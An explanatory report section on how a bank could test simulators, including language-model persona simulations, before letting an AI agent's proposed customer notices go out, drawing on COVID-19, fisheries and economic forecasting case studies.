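| Simulator X | 20 | 22 | 10 | Plan 1 (right) | Block both (wrong) |
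| Simulator Y | 11.5 | 10.5 | 1.5 | Plan 2 (wrong) | Pass both (right) |

Y's errors are much smaller, but a bank that relied on Y would choose the worse plan. To see why, let *h₁* and *h₂* be the true harms, with *h₁* the smaller, and let *e₁* and *e₂* be the errors in the forecasts. The simulator ranks the plans correctly if *h₁* + *e₁* is less than *h₂* + *e₂*, which is the same as

$$e_1 - e_2 < h_2 - h_1$$

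The right side, the true gap, is 2. X's errors are both +10, so they cancel and the left side is 0. Y's errors are +1.5 and −1.5, so the left side is 3 and the order flips. A simulator therefore ranks two plans correctly if it makes the same mistake about both, however large that mistake is.

Whether a simulator correctly judges a plan against a limit depends only on its error for that plan. Plan 1 is 5 units below the limit, so an error of +10 puts its forecast over the limit and an error of +1.5 doesn't. If X is always 10 units too high, the bank can subtract 10 and get both jobs right, but it needs results from past plans to know the size of the error and that it is constant. No single correction will fix Y, because subtracting the same number from both forecasts leaves them in the wrong order.

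Chance can also reverse a ranking if each plan gets its own random events. One plan may look worse only because a rumour started in more of its runs. Troost and colleagues recommend using common random numbers, so that both plans face the same random events. Suppose the harm from each plan varies between runs with a standard deviation of 10. With separate random events, the difference between the plans has a variance of 100 + 100 = 200. If shared events give the two results a correlation of 0.9, the variance falls to 200 − 2 × 0.9 × 100 = 20, and the modeller needs only a tenth as many runs for the same precision. Sharing events reduces noise in the comparison but does not correct errors in the simulator's rules.

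### Measures for choosing and for blocking

For choosing between plans, an obvious measure is rank correlation, which compares the simulator's order with the true one. It is 1 if the orders match and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. A common version for *n* plans is

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6 \sum d_i^2}{n(n^2 - 1)}$$

where *dᵢ* is the difference between plan *i*'s true rank and its forecast rank.

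Suppose five plans, A to E, have true harms of 2, 10, 11, 12 and 13. One simulator ranks them B, A, C, D, E from least to most harmful, so its rank correlation with the true order is 1 − (6 × 2)/120 = 0.9. Another ranks them A, E, D, C, B, so its rank correlation is 1 − (6 × 20)/120 = 0. But the first simulator leads the bank to choose B, which does 8 more units of harm than A, while the second leads it to choose A.

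Regret captures this, since it is 8 for the first simulator and 0 for the second. If the bank always carries out the top plan, average regret over many choices is the measure to use. Rank correlation is still useful when something else might rule out the top plan. For example, if the lawyers reject A, the bank would choose B using the first simulator, with no regret, and E using the second, with a regret of 3.

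Testing how well the simulator blocks harmful plans needs other measures, because the overall share of correct verdicts is a poor measure when harm is rare. Suppose that 20 of 1,000 plans are harmful, and that the check flags 60 plans, including 16 of the harmful ones. It clears four harmful plans and flags 44 harmless ones, so 95.2% of its verdicts are correct. A check that passed every plan would be correct 98% of the time. Results from the bank should therefore include recall, the share of harmful plans that the check flags (80% here), together with the number of harmless plans flagged. Twenty harmful plans are too few to estimate recall precisely. With 16 caught, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 56% to 94%.

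Forecast errors matter mainly when the true harm is near the limit. If the limit is 15 and the true harm is 1, a forecast of 5 still correctly passes the plan. If the true harm is 13, the same error of 4 can produce a forecast of 17, which blocks a plan that should have passed. Averaging errors over all plans hides this, because most plans are probably far from the limit. Troost and colleagues recommend penalising errors most heavily when they would change the conclusion. In a deforestation forecast, for instance, it doesn't matter whether the simulator confuses two crops that might replace the forest.

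They limit this advice to situations like the ones in the test data. For a new kind of plan, the bank has to trust the simulator's mechanism, and errors elsewhere are evidence against that mechanism. If the simulator gets withdrawals right but is badly wrong about helpline calls, the bank might ignore the helpline error for a routine notice but should take it seriously for the live count.

### When the plan changes how people respond

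In 1976, the economist Robert Lucas argued that a relationship found in past data may stop holding once somebody bases a policy on it, because people adapt to the policy. This argument is known as the Lucas critique. For example, unemployment had often been low when inflation was high, but if a government raised inflation deliberately to reduce unemployment, firms and workers would come to expect the inflation and the reduction would fade.

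Suppose the bank has occasionally, on no particular schedule, sent savers a letter saying that their money is safe, and each letter reduced withdrawals by a third. The agent proposes to send this letter whenever withdrawals start to rise. This works at first, but after three or four letters, savers have learned that a letter means other people are taking their money out, and the next one starts a rush to withdraw.

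A simulator fitted to the old letters would forecast a reduction of a third every time. It could pass a test on unseen letters, and even a randomised trial, if the test letters went out on the old irregular schedule. To expose the error, the bank would have to try the new rule long enough for savers to learn it.

Troost and colleagues ask modellers to check that whatever they hold fixed in the model would also stay fixed under the plan. Anything that would change has to be an input or be generated by the simulation. Here, the modeller would replace the fixed reduction with a rule for what savers infer from a letter based on when earlier letters arrived. This improves the simulator, but how fast savers learn is another unknown parameter, and the old records contain little information about it.

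Constant refitting may not help either. Edmonds and Gershenson note that a model tuned by feedback in one situation may give totally wrong answers if the situation changes fundamentally. Until a letter failed, the bank would be refitting its simulator only to letters that still worked, so the simulator might not predict the first failure.

### Two traps in testing on the past

Past events are attractive test cases because their outcomes are known, but a language model may have learned those outcomes in training. If the bank tests its simulator on the March 2023 run at Silicon Valley Bank, a correct forecast may come from memory, as in the Volkswagen case, even if the bank removes the names.

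The safer test cases are events that happened after the model's training data end, or private records the model has never seen. The bank can also compare the simulator's accuracy on events from before and after the cutoff. If accuracy drops sharply and the later events are no harder, memory probably accounts for some of the earlier success. The bank can also change a decisive fact in the description of a past event. If the description says that the state had insured every deposit in full and the simulator still forecasts the same run on the same day, it is probably reproducing the historical record. The bank has to repeat all of this when the supplier replaces the language model, because the new one may have trained on last year's test cases. An agent-based model with written rules has no such memory, but its modeller may know how the event ended and choose the rules accordingly.

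The other problem arises once the bank starts acting on the forecasts. Suppose the simulator forecasts a run, the bank withdraws the notice, and the weekend is quiet. The bank may have prevented a run, or there may never have been any danger. Settling this would require knowing what would have happened if the bank had sent the notice, which nobody can observe. Windrum and colleagues discuss the same difficulty in the history of industries, where one might ask whether the personal computer market would have developed in much the same way without IBM.

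The check's ordinary records are therefore not enough to calculate recall. In the example with 1,000 plans, the bank blocks 60 and sends 940, four of which do harm. These records are consistent with a recall of 0 out of 4, if none of the blocked plans would have done harm, and with 60 out of 64, or 94%, if all of them would have.

Even when the bank sends a notice, it sees only one outcome. A quiet weekend has a probability of 98% if the risk of a run is 2%, and 80% if the risk is 20%, so one quiet weekend barely favours the lower figure. If the weekends are independent and the risk stays the same, it takes 15 quiet weekends in a row to favour 2% over 20% by a factor of 20.

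### A test protocol for the bank

The bank should first write down what it wants to use the simulator for, which types of plan and which horizons the test covers, and what result counts as a pass. Troost and colleagues note that any threshold for a "sufficient" fit is subjective or conventional unless it follows from the question being asked. The bank can derive its threshold from the limit on withdrawals and from how much worse a false clearance would be than a needless block.

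It should then register the forecasts before the outcomes are known. Each record would contain the exact plan, the version of the simulator, the date, and the forecast probability of each outcome at each horizon. The register should cover every plan the agent proposes, including those the bank later rejects, so that nobody can leave out embarrassing cases afterwards. If somebody changes the simulator halfway through, the new version needs its own record.

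The same file should contain forecasts from simple baselines. Edmonds and Gershenson mention "no change" and "what happened last time", and Troost and colleagues add averages for the season or the group. If most notices have almost no effect, "no change" will have a small average error and may be hard to beat. But it forecasts the same result for every plan, so it can't rank them. A better baseline for ranking might be to prefer the notice that goes to the fewest people. The bank could also ask a compliance officer for a forecast, since a simulator that does worse than the officer is probably not worth running.

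Randomised trials come next, for plans whose worst plausible outcome is mild. If the bank chooses individual savers by lot, those who get the notice will tell others, and the difference between the groups will understate the effect. Choosing whole towns by lot reduces this problem. Still, every town uses the same app, so a trial in half of them won't show what happens to the app when everybody gets the notice. The bank can run the trial in 5, 10 and 20 of its 40 towns and check whether the simulator forecasts how the effect changes. A trial of one size isn't enough, because the effect can reverse at larger sizes, as it did when more of the AI drivers got the warning. The bank can also run small trials of some plans that the simulator would have blocked, where it can undo the damage, to get some of the missing information about needless blocks.

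The results need separate figures for each horizon and type of plan. Suppose the simulator picks the better of two plans in 180 of 200 comparisons (90%). It might have been right in 171 of 180 comparisons of routine letters (95%) but only 9 of 20 comparisons of plans that show savers what other savers are doing (45%). The live count is a plan of the second type, so the overall figure would be a poor guide to it, because the simulator did no better than chance on such plans. Likewise, good forecasts for the first two days are not evidence that the simulator can predict whether savers will still open fraud warnings in six months.

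For rare harms, the bank will probably have too few harmful plans to measure recall well. To show with 95% confidence that recall is above 90%, the check would have to catch 29 harmful plans out of 29, because a check with a recall of exactly 90% would do this about 5% of the time (0.9²⁹ ≈ 0.047). If 2% of plans are harmful, the bank would need the true outcomes of about 1,450 plans, which would take more than seven years to collect at 200 plans a year. Pooling records with other banks would be faster but, as Windrum and colleagues point out, it assumes that the same process produced all the records, and nobody can be sure that it did.

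## How social simulations have fared against events

A bank that needs seven years of records to test its simulator can meanwhile look at how simulations have done elsewhere. Governments and universities have relied on them for decisions about epidemics, fisheries and economies, and we can compare some of the forecasts with what happened. Several of these simulations were compartmental models, which are simpler than agent-based models. They only count how many people are in each state (such as susceptible, infected or recovered) and how many move between states each day. They are still relevant here because their forecasts depend on how people behave.

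### Early COVID-19 forecasts for Sweden

In spring 2020, Sweden kept its schools, restaurants and bars open and relied mainly on voluntary distancing. Because it never switched to a lockdown, forecasts of what would happen under its policy are easier to check than forecasts for countries that changed course.

Gerlee, Jöud and colleagues (2022), in *Computational models predicting the early development of the COVID-19 pandemic in Sweden*, reviewed the forecasts published that year. They found 1,672 articles and reports, of which 52 met their criteria on a first reading and 12 passed a full reading and a check for bias. They added four reports from the Public Health Agency that had failed the check, because these had influenced policy. They then compared the forecasts with official records, using the mean absolute percentage error:

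$$\text{MAPE} = \frac{100\%}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}\frac{|F_t - A_t|}{A_t}$$

Here *Fₜ* is the forecast for day *t* and *Aₜ* is the actual figure. If 100 patients were in intensive care and the forecast was 150, the error for that day is 50%. No forecast can be more than 100% too low, so an average error of several hundred per cent means the forecast was much too high.

Nobody could score the five forecasts of infections, because Sweden tested too few people to know the true number. Seven forecasts covered intensive care in the Stockholm region. The two best were versions of a compartmental model that Sjödin, Johansson and colleagues (2020) describe in *COVID-19 healthcare demand and mortality in Sweden*.

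| Forecast of intensive-care patients | Data behind it | Average error |
|---|---|---|
| Sjödin and colleagues, final version | Records to the end of May, after the peak | 14% |
| Sjödin and colleagues, preprint | Records up to and including the peak | 22% |
| Public Health Agency, three reports | Not fitted to Swedish records | 224%, 277%, 346% |
| Individual-based model, two versions | Records from before the peak | 868%, 931% |

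Five forecasts of deaths had errors of 18%, 23%, 43%, 49% and 390%. Across both outcomes, then, four results out of twelve were below 30%, which is the limit for "acceptable" in the review's methods. (The abstract puts the limit at 20%, which only two of them meet.)

Much of the 14% figure reflects how well the model fits known data rather than how well it predicts, because the number of patients had already peaked when the modellers fitted the final version. That version had an error of 49% on deaths.

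The model also produced five scenarios, from no public health measures to strong distancing with better isolation of the infected, and projected deaths by 1 September ranged from 5,000 to 41,000. Gerlee and colleagues scored the scenario that the model's makers had fitted to the data. In *Mathematical Models for COVID-19 Pandemic*, Adiga, Dubhashi and colleagues (2020) judged the same group's forecasts for several policies, including about 40,000 deaths with distancing alone, to be "way off the mark". The two reviews probably disagree because they treated different scenarios as the forecast. When scenarios span an eightfold range, one is likely to be close to the truth. If the bank's simulator produces several scenarios, its register should identify the one that counts as the forecast.

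More data did not reliably improve the forecasts either. The two earliest forecasts of deaths were the best and the worst of the five. One forecast by the European Centre for Disease Prevention and Control had an error of 23%. Another, which it published about three months later and fitted to far more data, had an error of 43%. Gerlee and colleagues suggest that if a model's structure fits the start of an epidemic poorly, fitting it to a longer record usually won't make it accurate.

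### The forecast of 96,000 deaths

The only model in the table that simulated individuals produced the forecasts with the largest errors on intensive care. According to Adiga and colleagues, the modellers adapted a design from Imperial College London. They used Swedish statistics to give each simulated person an age, a household and often a school or workplace, and let the virus spread through the resulting contacts. They set the transmission rate so that the model matched either the growth in Swedish deaths between 21 March and 6 April or a doubling time from Europe-wide data.

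The model forecast that under Sweden's existing strategy, intensive-care demand would peak in May at more than 40 times the pre-pandemic capacity. At the actual peak, at least 20% of Sweden's intensive-care capacity was free. The median forecast was 96,000 deaths, with a 95% interval from 52,000 to 183,000. By 18 June, Sweden had recorded fewer than 5,000 deaths, less than a tenth of the interval's lower end.

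Exponential growth explains part of the difficulty. Suppose infections double every three days in one model and every four in another. After 24 days, they have grown by a factor of 2⁸ = 256 in the first model and 2⁶ = 64 in the second, a fourfold difference. After 48 days, the factors are 65,536 and 4,096, a sixteenfold difference. A few weeks of patchy death records may not be enough to tell which doubling time is right.

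People also change their behaviour during an epidemic, and Adiga and colleagues consider this the fundamental reason why long-term forecasts mislead. A dire forecast can lead people to stay at home, which is one reason why nobody can check a forecast of a disaster that was averted. In *Inherently high uncertainty in predicting the time evolution of epidemics*, Park, Kim and Lee (2021) found that even a small behavioural feedback could delay the peak of a simulated epidemic by up to 50%.

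This forecast was for the strategy Sweden was already following. Adiga and colleagues defend epidemic modellers accused of spreading panic by arguing that the most alarming figures described what would happen if governments did nothing. That is a fair defence of many forecasts, but it doesn't apply here.

### Stockholm when the rules hardly changed

To test whether the confusion of the first few months explained all of these errors, Carlsson and Söderberg-Nauclér (2022) studied a calmer period in *COVID-19 Modeling Outcome versus Reality in Sweden*. From September 2020 to May 2021, testing was widely available and the restrictions in Stockholm changed little. They fitted a standard compartmental model with six age groups to the cases in September and October.

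The model fitted those two months very well. In November, its curve kept climbing while the real one levelled off and then fell, and its projection ended up at about three times the real figure. Anyone using it to set policy would have called for a lockdown, but the wave ended without one.

They considered two explanations. People may have gradually reduced their contacts, or some of the population may have been protected from the start. Adding some "artificial pre-immunity" to the model made the fit almost perfect. They favour the second explanation because the fall in contacts the model would otherwise need doesn't match data on people's movements, the changes in restrictions or the school holidays.

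The good fit is weak evidence because the modellers added the assumption after seeing the outcome. Movement data also record where people go, not how closely they mix there. The modellers' related work shows that variation in how susceptible or sociable people are can have the same effect in a model as pre-immunity, which is why they call the pre-immunity artificial. This is another case of equifinality, and the difference between the explanations matters for policy. If people had been avoiding each other, cases could have surged once they stopped, but a surge would have been much less likely if the virus was running out of people to infect.

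### CovidSim and the size of the error bars

CovidSim is the Imperial College code used for Report 9, the March 2020 report that helped turn British policy towards suppressing the virus. It simulates individuals who meet in households, schools, universities and workplaces, and has 940 input parameters. Most of these either don't apply to COVID-19 or have little effect on the predicted number of deaths, but some have a large effect.

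A modeller can test how uncertainty about the inputs affects the forecast by giving each important input a plausible range, running the code thousands of times with values from those ranges, and comparing the spread of the results with the spread of the inputs. Spread is usually measured as the standard deviation divided by the mean. The results below come from 3,000 runs of each scenario, with 19 inputs varied.

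| Scenario | Average spread of the inputs | Spread of forecast deaths | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict: closures begin at 60 new intensive-care cases a week | 0.195 | 0.610 | 3.1 |
| Looser: closures begin at 400 new intensive-care cases a week | 0.195 | 0.387 | 2.0 |

For the strict scenario, Report 9 gave a single figure of 8,700 deaths. The average over the plausible inputs was almost twice as high, and some unlikely but possible combinations of inputs gave five or six times as many deaths as the report. Three inputs accounted for about half of the variance. Two of them depend on what people and governments do: how well social distancing works and how soon the isolation of cases begins. The third is how long an infected person takes to become infectious.

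The recorded deaths in Britain still did not fit the resulting range well in either scenario, and were clearly above it in the strict one. One likely reason is that the epidemic began earlier than the start date set in the code. The range was too narrow because it covered uncertainty about 19 inputs but not about the start date, the policy or the model's rules.

Models of the same family therefore greatly overestimated deaths in Sweden and underestimated them in Britain. Report 9 mainly concluded that doing nothing would be disastrous and that a country would need several measures at once. Neither conclusion depends on whether the death count is 8,700 or 50,000, and Report 9 did not claim to forecast deaths over the following months.

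### Cornell's decision to reopen

In the summer of 2020, Cornell University had to decide whether to bring students back to its main campus in Ithaca, New York, or teach them online. Frazier, Cashore and colleagues (2022), in *Modeling for COVID-19 college reopening decisions*, describe the compartmental model they built to advise the university.

Teaching online would not have kept all of Cornell's students away from Ithaca. Many had already signed leases, and a survey showed that many planned to return whatever the university did. Cornell could require students to test regularly and follow rules on gatherings if the campus opened. Fewer would come if it stayed closed, but the university would have little control over those who did. The modellers therefore simulated an outbreak under both options.

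The modelers didn't know how contagious the virus would be among students, how well tests and contact tracing would work, or how many infected people would show symptoms. They gave each uncertain parameter a plausible range and ran the model with 2,000 combinations of values spread evenly across those ranges. The baseline forecast was about 250 infections, but several parameters could each change it by more than 500, so the modelers could not accurately forecast the number of infections.

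They then drew another 200 combinations, favoring values near the middle of each range, and simulated both options with each combination. Opening the campus led to fewer infections in almost all of them and only slightly more in the rest. Much of the uncertainty cancelled out of the comparison because, for example, a more contagious virus would have made the outbreak worse under either option. Like Simulator X, the model could rank two options without forecasting either accurately.

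Cornell opened the campus and tested most students once or twice a week, and 75% of students returned. Fewer than 250 students and employees caught the virus in the autumn term, and fewer than 1,044 did over the academic year.

The autumn figure was close to the paper's central scenario, but Frazier and colleagues call this match "accidental" because small changes to the inputs would have changed the forecast a lot. The paper's central scenario also differs from the one they gave the university in June 2020, which used more cautious values for three key parameters. They acknowledge that the forecasts they released that summer were conservative.

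It is harder to establish whether opening was the better choice, because the online term never took place. The modellers refitted the model to what had happened. In the refitted model, online teaching would have done as well as opening only if more than 80% of the returning students had kept taking voluntary tests. This supports the decision to open, but it comes from the same model, and the people who gave the advice also wrote the assessment.

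The circumstances were unusually favourable. Cornell's veterinary college could process large numbers of tests, infection rates in Ithaca were lower than in much of the country, and the nearest big cities were several hours away. Few students commuted, most followed the rules, and the university had a hotel for people in quarantine. A university without these advantages couldn't assume the same plan would work.

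Cornell could also correct its mistakes quickly, because the forecasts were only part of a system that measured infections every week and acted on the results. The modellers had simulated rules for closing the campus if cases passed a set number within a few weeks, and these rules limited the damage when the inputs were bad. When a cluster of cases appeared among business students in March 2021, the university tested them more often and locked down their programme for a week. In August 2021, as the Delta variant spread, the testing plan proved too weak almost at once, and the university strengthened it.

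### Canada's northern cod

The cod fishery off Newfoundland and Labrador shows what can happen when a reassuring forecast goes uncorrected for years. Edmonds and ní Aodha (2019) use this case in *Using agent-based simulation to inform policy* to warn modellers and to argue for an alternative to prediction. The models estimated the number of fish and how many of them boats could safely catch, so they were not social simulations, but they still affected people because the fishing industry invested based on the results.

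During the 1980s, the assessments showed the stock growing, while inshore fishermen repeatedly warned that it was in trouble. Their warnings prompted several official inquiries, but these relied on the models and missed the decline. In 1989, the fisheries department revised its models and found that it had overestimated the stock by up to a factor of two. On 2 July 1992, the government banned cod fishing in the area, and 30,000 people lost their jobs that day.

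An error of this size is small compared with those in Sweden, but it fell on the dangerous side. Suppose the stock can replace 25% of its numbers each year and the government allows boats to catch 20% of the estimated stock. If the estimate is correct, the stock grows. If the estimate is twice the true number, the boats take 40% of the fish, and the stock shrinks every year until somebody notices. (These percentages are invented.)

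An official inquiry, the Harris report, blamed short and unreliable data series, overconfidence and weak peer review. Edmonds and ní Aodha also cite a scholar who argues that scientists and policymakers were so committed to the idea of a recovering stock that they read it back into the models. Researchers have also attributed the collapse to overfishing, environmental changes and poor management, so it is too simple to say that the models caused it. But the models helped discredit the one group whose evidence, which came from a separate source, pointed the other way.

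People's reactions to the forecasts had opposite effects in Sweden and Newfoundland. An alarming forecast tends to prove too high because it makes people more careful. When a forecast is reassuring, people carry on as before, and in a fishery this makes the outcome worse than predicted. The second case corresponds to a simulator wrongly clearing an AI agent's plan. If the simulator approves one warning notice after another and the bank responds to each approval by sending more, the notices could exhaust savers' attention much as fishing depleted the cod. Branch staff who hear customers complain about the notices would be in the same position as the inshore fishermen.

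### Economic agent-based models

Economists have produced the most encouraging results for agent-based models. In recent years, besides reproducing past patterns, they have started models from the actual state of a particular economy and compared the forecasts with later figures.

The best-known model of this kind, by Poledna and colleagues, represents the Austrian economy at full scale, with its households, firms, government and banking. *BeforeIT.jl* (2025), which presents software for running this model, reports that the model's short-term forecasts are competitive with those of two standard methods. One is vector autoregression, which predicts several economic series from their own past values. The other, which central banks use widely, derives forecasts from equations that assume households and firms plan optimally. Matching this second method is not very demanding, since *Macroeconomic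 Forecasting from Input-Output Tables Alone* (2026) cites evidence that such models are no more accurate than simple benchmarks beyond one quarter.

A harder test is whether success in one country carries over to others. In *Forecasting Macroeconomic Dynamics using a Calibrated Data-Driven Agent-based Model*, Wiese, Kaszowska-Mojsa and colleagues (2024) ran the Austrian model for 38 countries from 20 starting dates between 2013 and 2017, at horizons from one quarter to three years. They also built their own model, which adds a housing market and more realistic households. They fitted seven of its parameters to data from before the test period, whereas the Austrian model takes all its parameter values directly from data. The benchmark was an AR(1) model, which predicts the next quarter's growth using only the latest quarter's growth.

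| Forecast error compared with AR(1) | Austrian model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| GDP | 3–12% larger | 38–63% smaller |
| Inflation | Between 2% larger and 4% smaller | 44–63% smaller |
| Household consumption | 12–22% larger | 35–60% smaller |
| Investment | 28–31% smaller | 51–62% smaller |

The Austrian model, which had done well in Austria, was slightly worse than a one-line formula at forecasting GDP across the 38 countries, but clearly better at forecasting investment. The new model beat the Austrian one in 33 countries. These results are the strongest evidence in this section that an agent-based model can forecast a society's overall behaviour, because they cover many countries and dates and compare the model with a simple alternative.

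The test has limits that matter for vetting. The team knew the outcomes when they built the model, though they didn't fit the model to them. They measured error as a median over countries and starting dates because outliers don't affect a median. Only forecasts from the four starting dates in 2017, out of 20 in total, reach the pandemic year of 2020, so a model could miss that year's collapse completely and its score would barely change. A median is reasonable for ordinary forecasting, but a bank that vets notices cares most about the outliers. The test also covered only what would happen next, not how an economy would respond to one policy rather than another.

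*Data-Driven Economic Agent-Based Models* (Pangallo and del Rio-Chanona, 2024) describes a 2020 forecast by Pichler and colleagues of the fall in British output for the second quarter. They published it before the outcome was known, and it was more accurate than the forecasts of most public and private institutions. The modellers used the restrictions the government had imposed on each industry as inputs and simulated how the disruption would spread from one industry to another. This was a real success, but it was a single forecast over a short horizon, and the modellers didn't have to predict the policy.

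Two other examples in their review are weaker evidence of foresight because both models appeared after the events they reproduced. A model of Louisiana after Hurricane Katrina matched the recovery of jobs and industries for a year, and a model of housing in Washington, D.C. reproduced the boom and bust from 1997 to 2009. In the housing model, tighter limits on mortgages restrained the bubble much better than higher interest rates did. The real market may have responded the same way, but nobody can rerun those years to check.

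### What separates the better forecasts from the worse

A forecast's horizon matters, but it is better measured in rounds of growth or imitation than in days or months. In the 38-country test, the typical error of the AR(1) forecast of GDP rose by a little over half as the horizon lengthened from one quarter to three years. In the example with infections doubling every three or four days, the gap between the two forecasts grew from 4-fold to 16-fold in just over three weeks. If savers copy each other several times a day, a two-day forecast of a bank run may be long-range, while a six-month forecast of how many savers use the app is probably short-range.

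Epidemic models often failed to beat very simple forecasts, even over a few weeks. Gerlee and colleagues report on an American project that collected COVID-19 forecasts before the outcomes were known. Only half of the 23 models it evaluated were more accurate than a naive baseline. A combination of all the forecasts was the most accurate in that project, but not in a similar one in Germany and Poland.

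The simulations that did well differ from those that did badly more clearly in having fresh, independent measurements than in how detailed they were. Cornell tested most of the people it was modelling at least once a week. Sweden didn't know how many people were infected, and the Canadian assessments relied on short, unreliable data series and discounted what inshore fishermen saw. The Swedish model that represented individual households and workplaces predicted intensive care use much less accurately than cruder models did. But it also had less data than the two most accurate models, so the detail may not have been at fault.

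Stable behaviour also helps, but it isn't sufficient. Households and firms in an ordinary year do roughly what they did the year before, which probably explains some of the success of economic simulations. In Stockholm, the rules hardly changed for nine months, yet the standard model still overshot threefold.

The type of question may matter most. Cornell's modellers couldn't forecast the number of infections, but they found an answer that held for nearly every plausible set of inputs. Comparing two versions of a routine notice is a similar question. Checking a plan against a limit on withdrawals requires forecasting the actual number, and the Swedish forecasts and CovidSim got their numbers wrong. The live count also requires forecasting a number, and it allows many rounds of imitation.

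These conclusions come from a handful of cases that nobody picked at random. Pangallo and del Rio-Chanona acknowledge choosing success stories. Edmonds and ní Aodha wanted a cautionary tale, and Cornell's modellers wrote up a decision that had turned out well. A university whose model led to a large outbreak would have had less reason to publish the details. If many teams make forecasts, one may also come close by luck, and people will remember that team's paper.

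The Swedish review is less exposed to this problem because its reviewers searched for every published forecast and scored the bad ones along with the good. But it covers only one country and one epidemic, and it leaves out the unpublished models that regional health authorities used. Only four of the studies that Gerlee and colleagues assessed included any attempt to check their own forecasts, and only two of those quantified the result.

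## Checking simulated people built from language models

Language-model simulations are too new to have been tested much against real events. Most of the evidence about them comes from simpler tests, in which researchers give simulated and real people the same questions or experiments and see how closely the results agree.

### How a language model plays a person

The simplest method is a persona prompt. The modeller writes a description, such as "You are a 61-year-old widow with £14,000 in savings", adds the bank's notice, and asks the language model what this person would do. The description may include the person's answers to hundreds of survey questions or the transcript of an interview. If the simulation covers many days, the modeller keeps a file of what has happened to each simulated person. Before each decision, a program adds the relevant entries to the prompt, so that Thursday's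 prompt includes the notice the widow read on Tuesday. Taillandier and colleagues warn that simulated people who depend on such memories may still become inconsistent over long runs. Another option is to fine-tune the model on real people's answers.

The simulated widow can react to events for which nobody wrote a rule, and also to what other people call those events. Savers who withdraw money on the same day may think nothing of it until a newspaper calls it a run on the bank, which leads more people to withdraw theirs. In *Do Large Language Models Solve the Problems of Agent-Based Modeling?*, Larooij and Törnberg suggest that language models could let researchers study this kind of feedback, which older agent-based models rarely included.

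### Answers, averages and effects

A simulated population can be right about individuals, the group average, or the effect of a treatment without being right about the others. Suppose 10% of savers withdraw money in an ordinary week and 14% do so after a notice.

| | Withdrawals without the notice | Withdrawals with the notice | Effect of the notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real savers | 10% | 14% | 4 points |
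| Simulator P (nobody ever withdraws) | 0% | 0% | 0 points |
| Simulator Q | 12% | 13% | 1 point |
| Simulator R | 30% | 34% | 4 points |

For vetting a plan, accuracy on the effect matters most. P predicts the behaviour of 88% of individuals correctly, averaged over the two conditions, but would never detect a harmful notice. Q's averages are within 2 points of the truth, but it predicts only a quarter of the effect. R's averages are both 20 points too high, but the errors cancel, as Simulator X's did, so its predicted effect is exactly right. The bank could add this 4-point effect to the 10% in its own records and get the correct 14%.

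### Predicting one person's answers

The best-known study of individuals is *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, by Park, Zou and colleagues (2024). An AI interviewer spoke with each of 1,052 American adults for about two hours about their lives and views. They also filled in surveys, played five economic games for real money and took part in five experiments. They repeated these measures two weeks later, which showed how consistent each person was over time. In a later revision of the study, Claude Opus 5.5 played each participant and answered 150 questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey of attitudes. The researchers left the participant's own answer to each question out of the prompt.

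| Basis for the prediction | Share of answers correct |
|---|---|
| The most common answer in the sample | 59.3% |
| A short self-description | 59.7% |
| Demographic facts | 60.4% |
| Survey answers | 69.3% |
| Interview transcript | 69.4% |
| Interview and survey answers | 72.8% |
| Interview and survey answers, with a fine-tuned model | 75.2% |
| The person's own answers two weeks later | 79.5% |

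Interviews and surveys clearly help the language model predict individuals' answers, whereas using demographic facts is barely better than guessing the most common answer. Researchers sometimes divide the model's scores by how consistently people repeat their own answers, which raises 72.8% to 92%. Guessing the most common answer for everyone scores 75% on that scale, so a high score partly reflects how predictable the questions are.

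The interviews didn't help with the economic games. On a scale from 0 to 1, predicting that everyone would make the average choice gave an error of 0.28. The simulated people's error was 0.27 with demographic facts and 0.29 with interviews and surveys. The participants' own choices differed by 0.21 when they played again two weeks later. Deciding whether to withdraw savings is probably more like these games than like a survey question, since real money is at stake and the outcome can depend on what others do.

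A harder test of individual prediction gave worse results. *Digital twins are funhouse mirrors* (Peng, Brucks and colleagues, 2026) tested "digital twins", simulated people who were each based on one real person's answers to more than 500 questions. The 1,784 participants and their twins took part in 19 new studies with 164 outcomes. On a measure where 1 is perfect, the twins' accuracy was 0.748. Simulated people given only demographic facts scored 0.746, those given no personal information scored 0.734, and random answers scored 0.629. The twins were somewhat better at predicting how people differed from one another, but the average correlation between their answers and the real ones was only 0.20.

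The two studies differ partly in how they measured success. Peng and colleagues point out that the original interview study used correlations across questions for each person, while their own study used correlations across people for each question. If almost everybody supports one policy and opposes another, a simulator that gives every person the national average will do well across questions, but it won't show which savers are nervous. The studies also used different language models and different personal information. In the revised interview study, people simulated from interviews and surveys were recognisably individual, agreeing with their real counterparts 73% of the time and with a generic simulated person 64% of the time. Peng's twins were closer to the generic person than to the real people they were based on.

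Simulating a person may not even be the best way to predict that person's behaviour. Bojić, Felfernig and colleagues (2026), in *Persona-prompted LLM agents achieve modest but genuine prediction of human social media*, used 27 language models to predict how 1,511 Serbians would react to 56 social media posts. When the choice was between like and dislike, the simulated people scored 0.29 on a measure that gives 1 for perfect prediction and 0 for ignoring the input. An ordinary text classifier scored 0.36. (The classifier had the advantage of training on human reactions.)

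### Group averages and the missing extremes

If errors about individuals cancel out, the bank doesn't need to know what each widow will do. In the twin study, many of these errors didn't cancel out. The twins' average answer differed from the human average by 0.35 standard deviations, so it was about as accurate as a survey of ten people.

A model trained for the purpose can do better. *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026) describes one that got the direction of differences between groups right 84.3% of the time, compared with 76.8% for a statistical model based on demographics. On new questions from familiar surveys, about 4.5% of its answers would have had to move to another option to match the real distribution. That is about one percentage point better than the 5.6% for the very crude assumption that every group answers like the whole country.

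Simulated people also tend to be too alike. In Peng's study, the twins' answers varied less than the humans' on 154 of the 164 outcomes. Park and colleagues found that the standard deviation of simulated answers was 70% of the human figure when the simulations were built from demographic facts, and 87% when they were built from interviews and surveys.

Underestimating how much people vary matters a great deal for rare harms. Suppose worry among the bank's 400,000 savers follows a bell curve with a mean of 40 and a standard deviation of 20, and anyone above 80 rushes to withdraw. About 9,100 savers are above 80. A simulator with the correct mean but only 70% of the spread would put about 860 there. With 87% of the spread, it would put about 4,300 there, which is still fewer than half the actual number.

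### Predicting the effect of a treatment

An experiment on simulated people measures how a treatment changes the language model's output. *Statistical Foundations of LLM-based A/B Testing* (2026) treats this output as a surrogate, something researchers measure in place of the outcome they care about, and examines when the treatment has the same effect on both. The prompt can also distort the measured effect. The output may not reflect how the treatment works if the prompt conceals that there is one, but explaining the experiment in the prompt may itself change the output.

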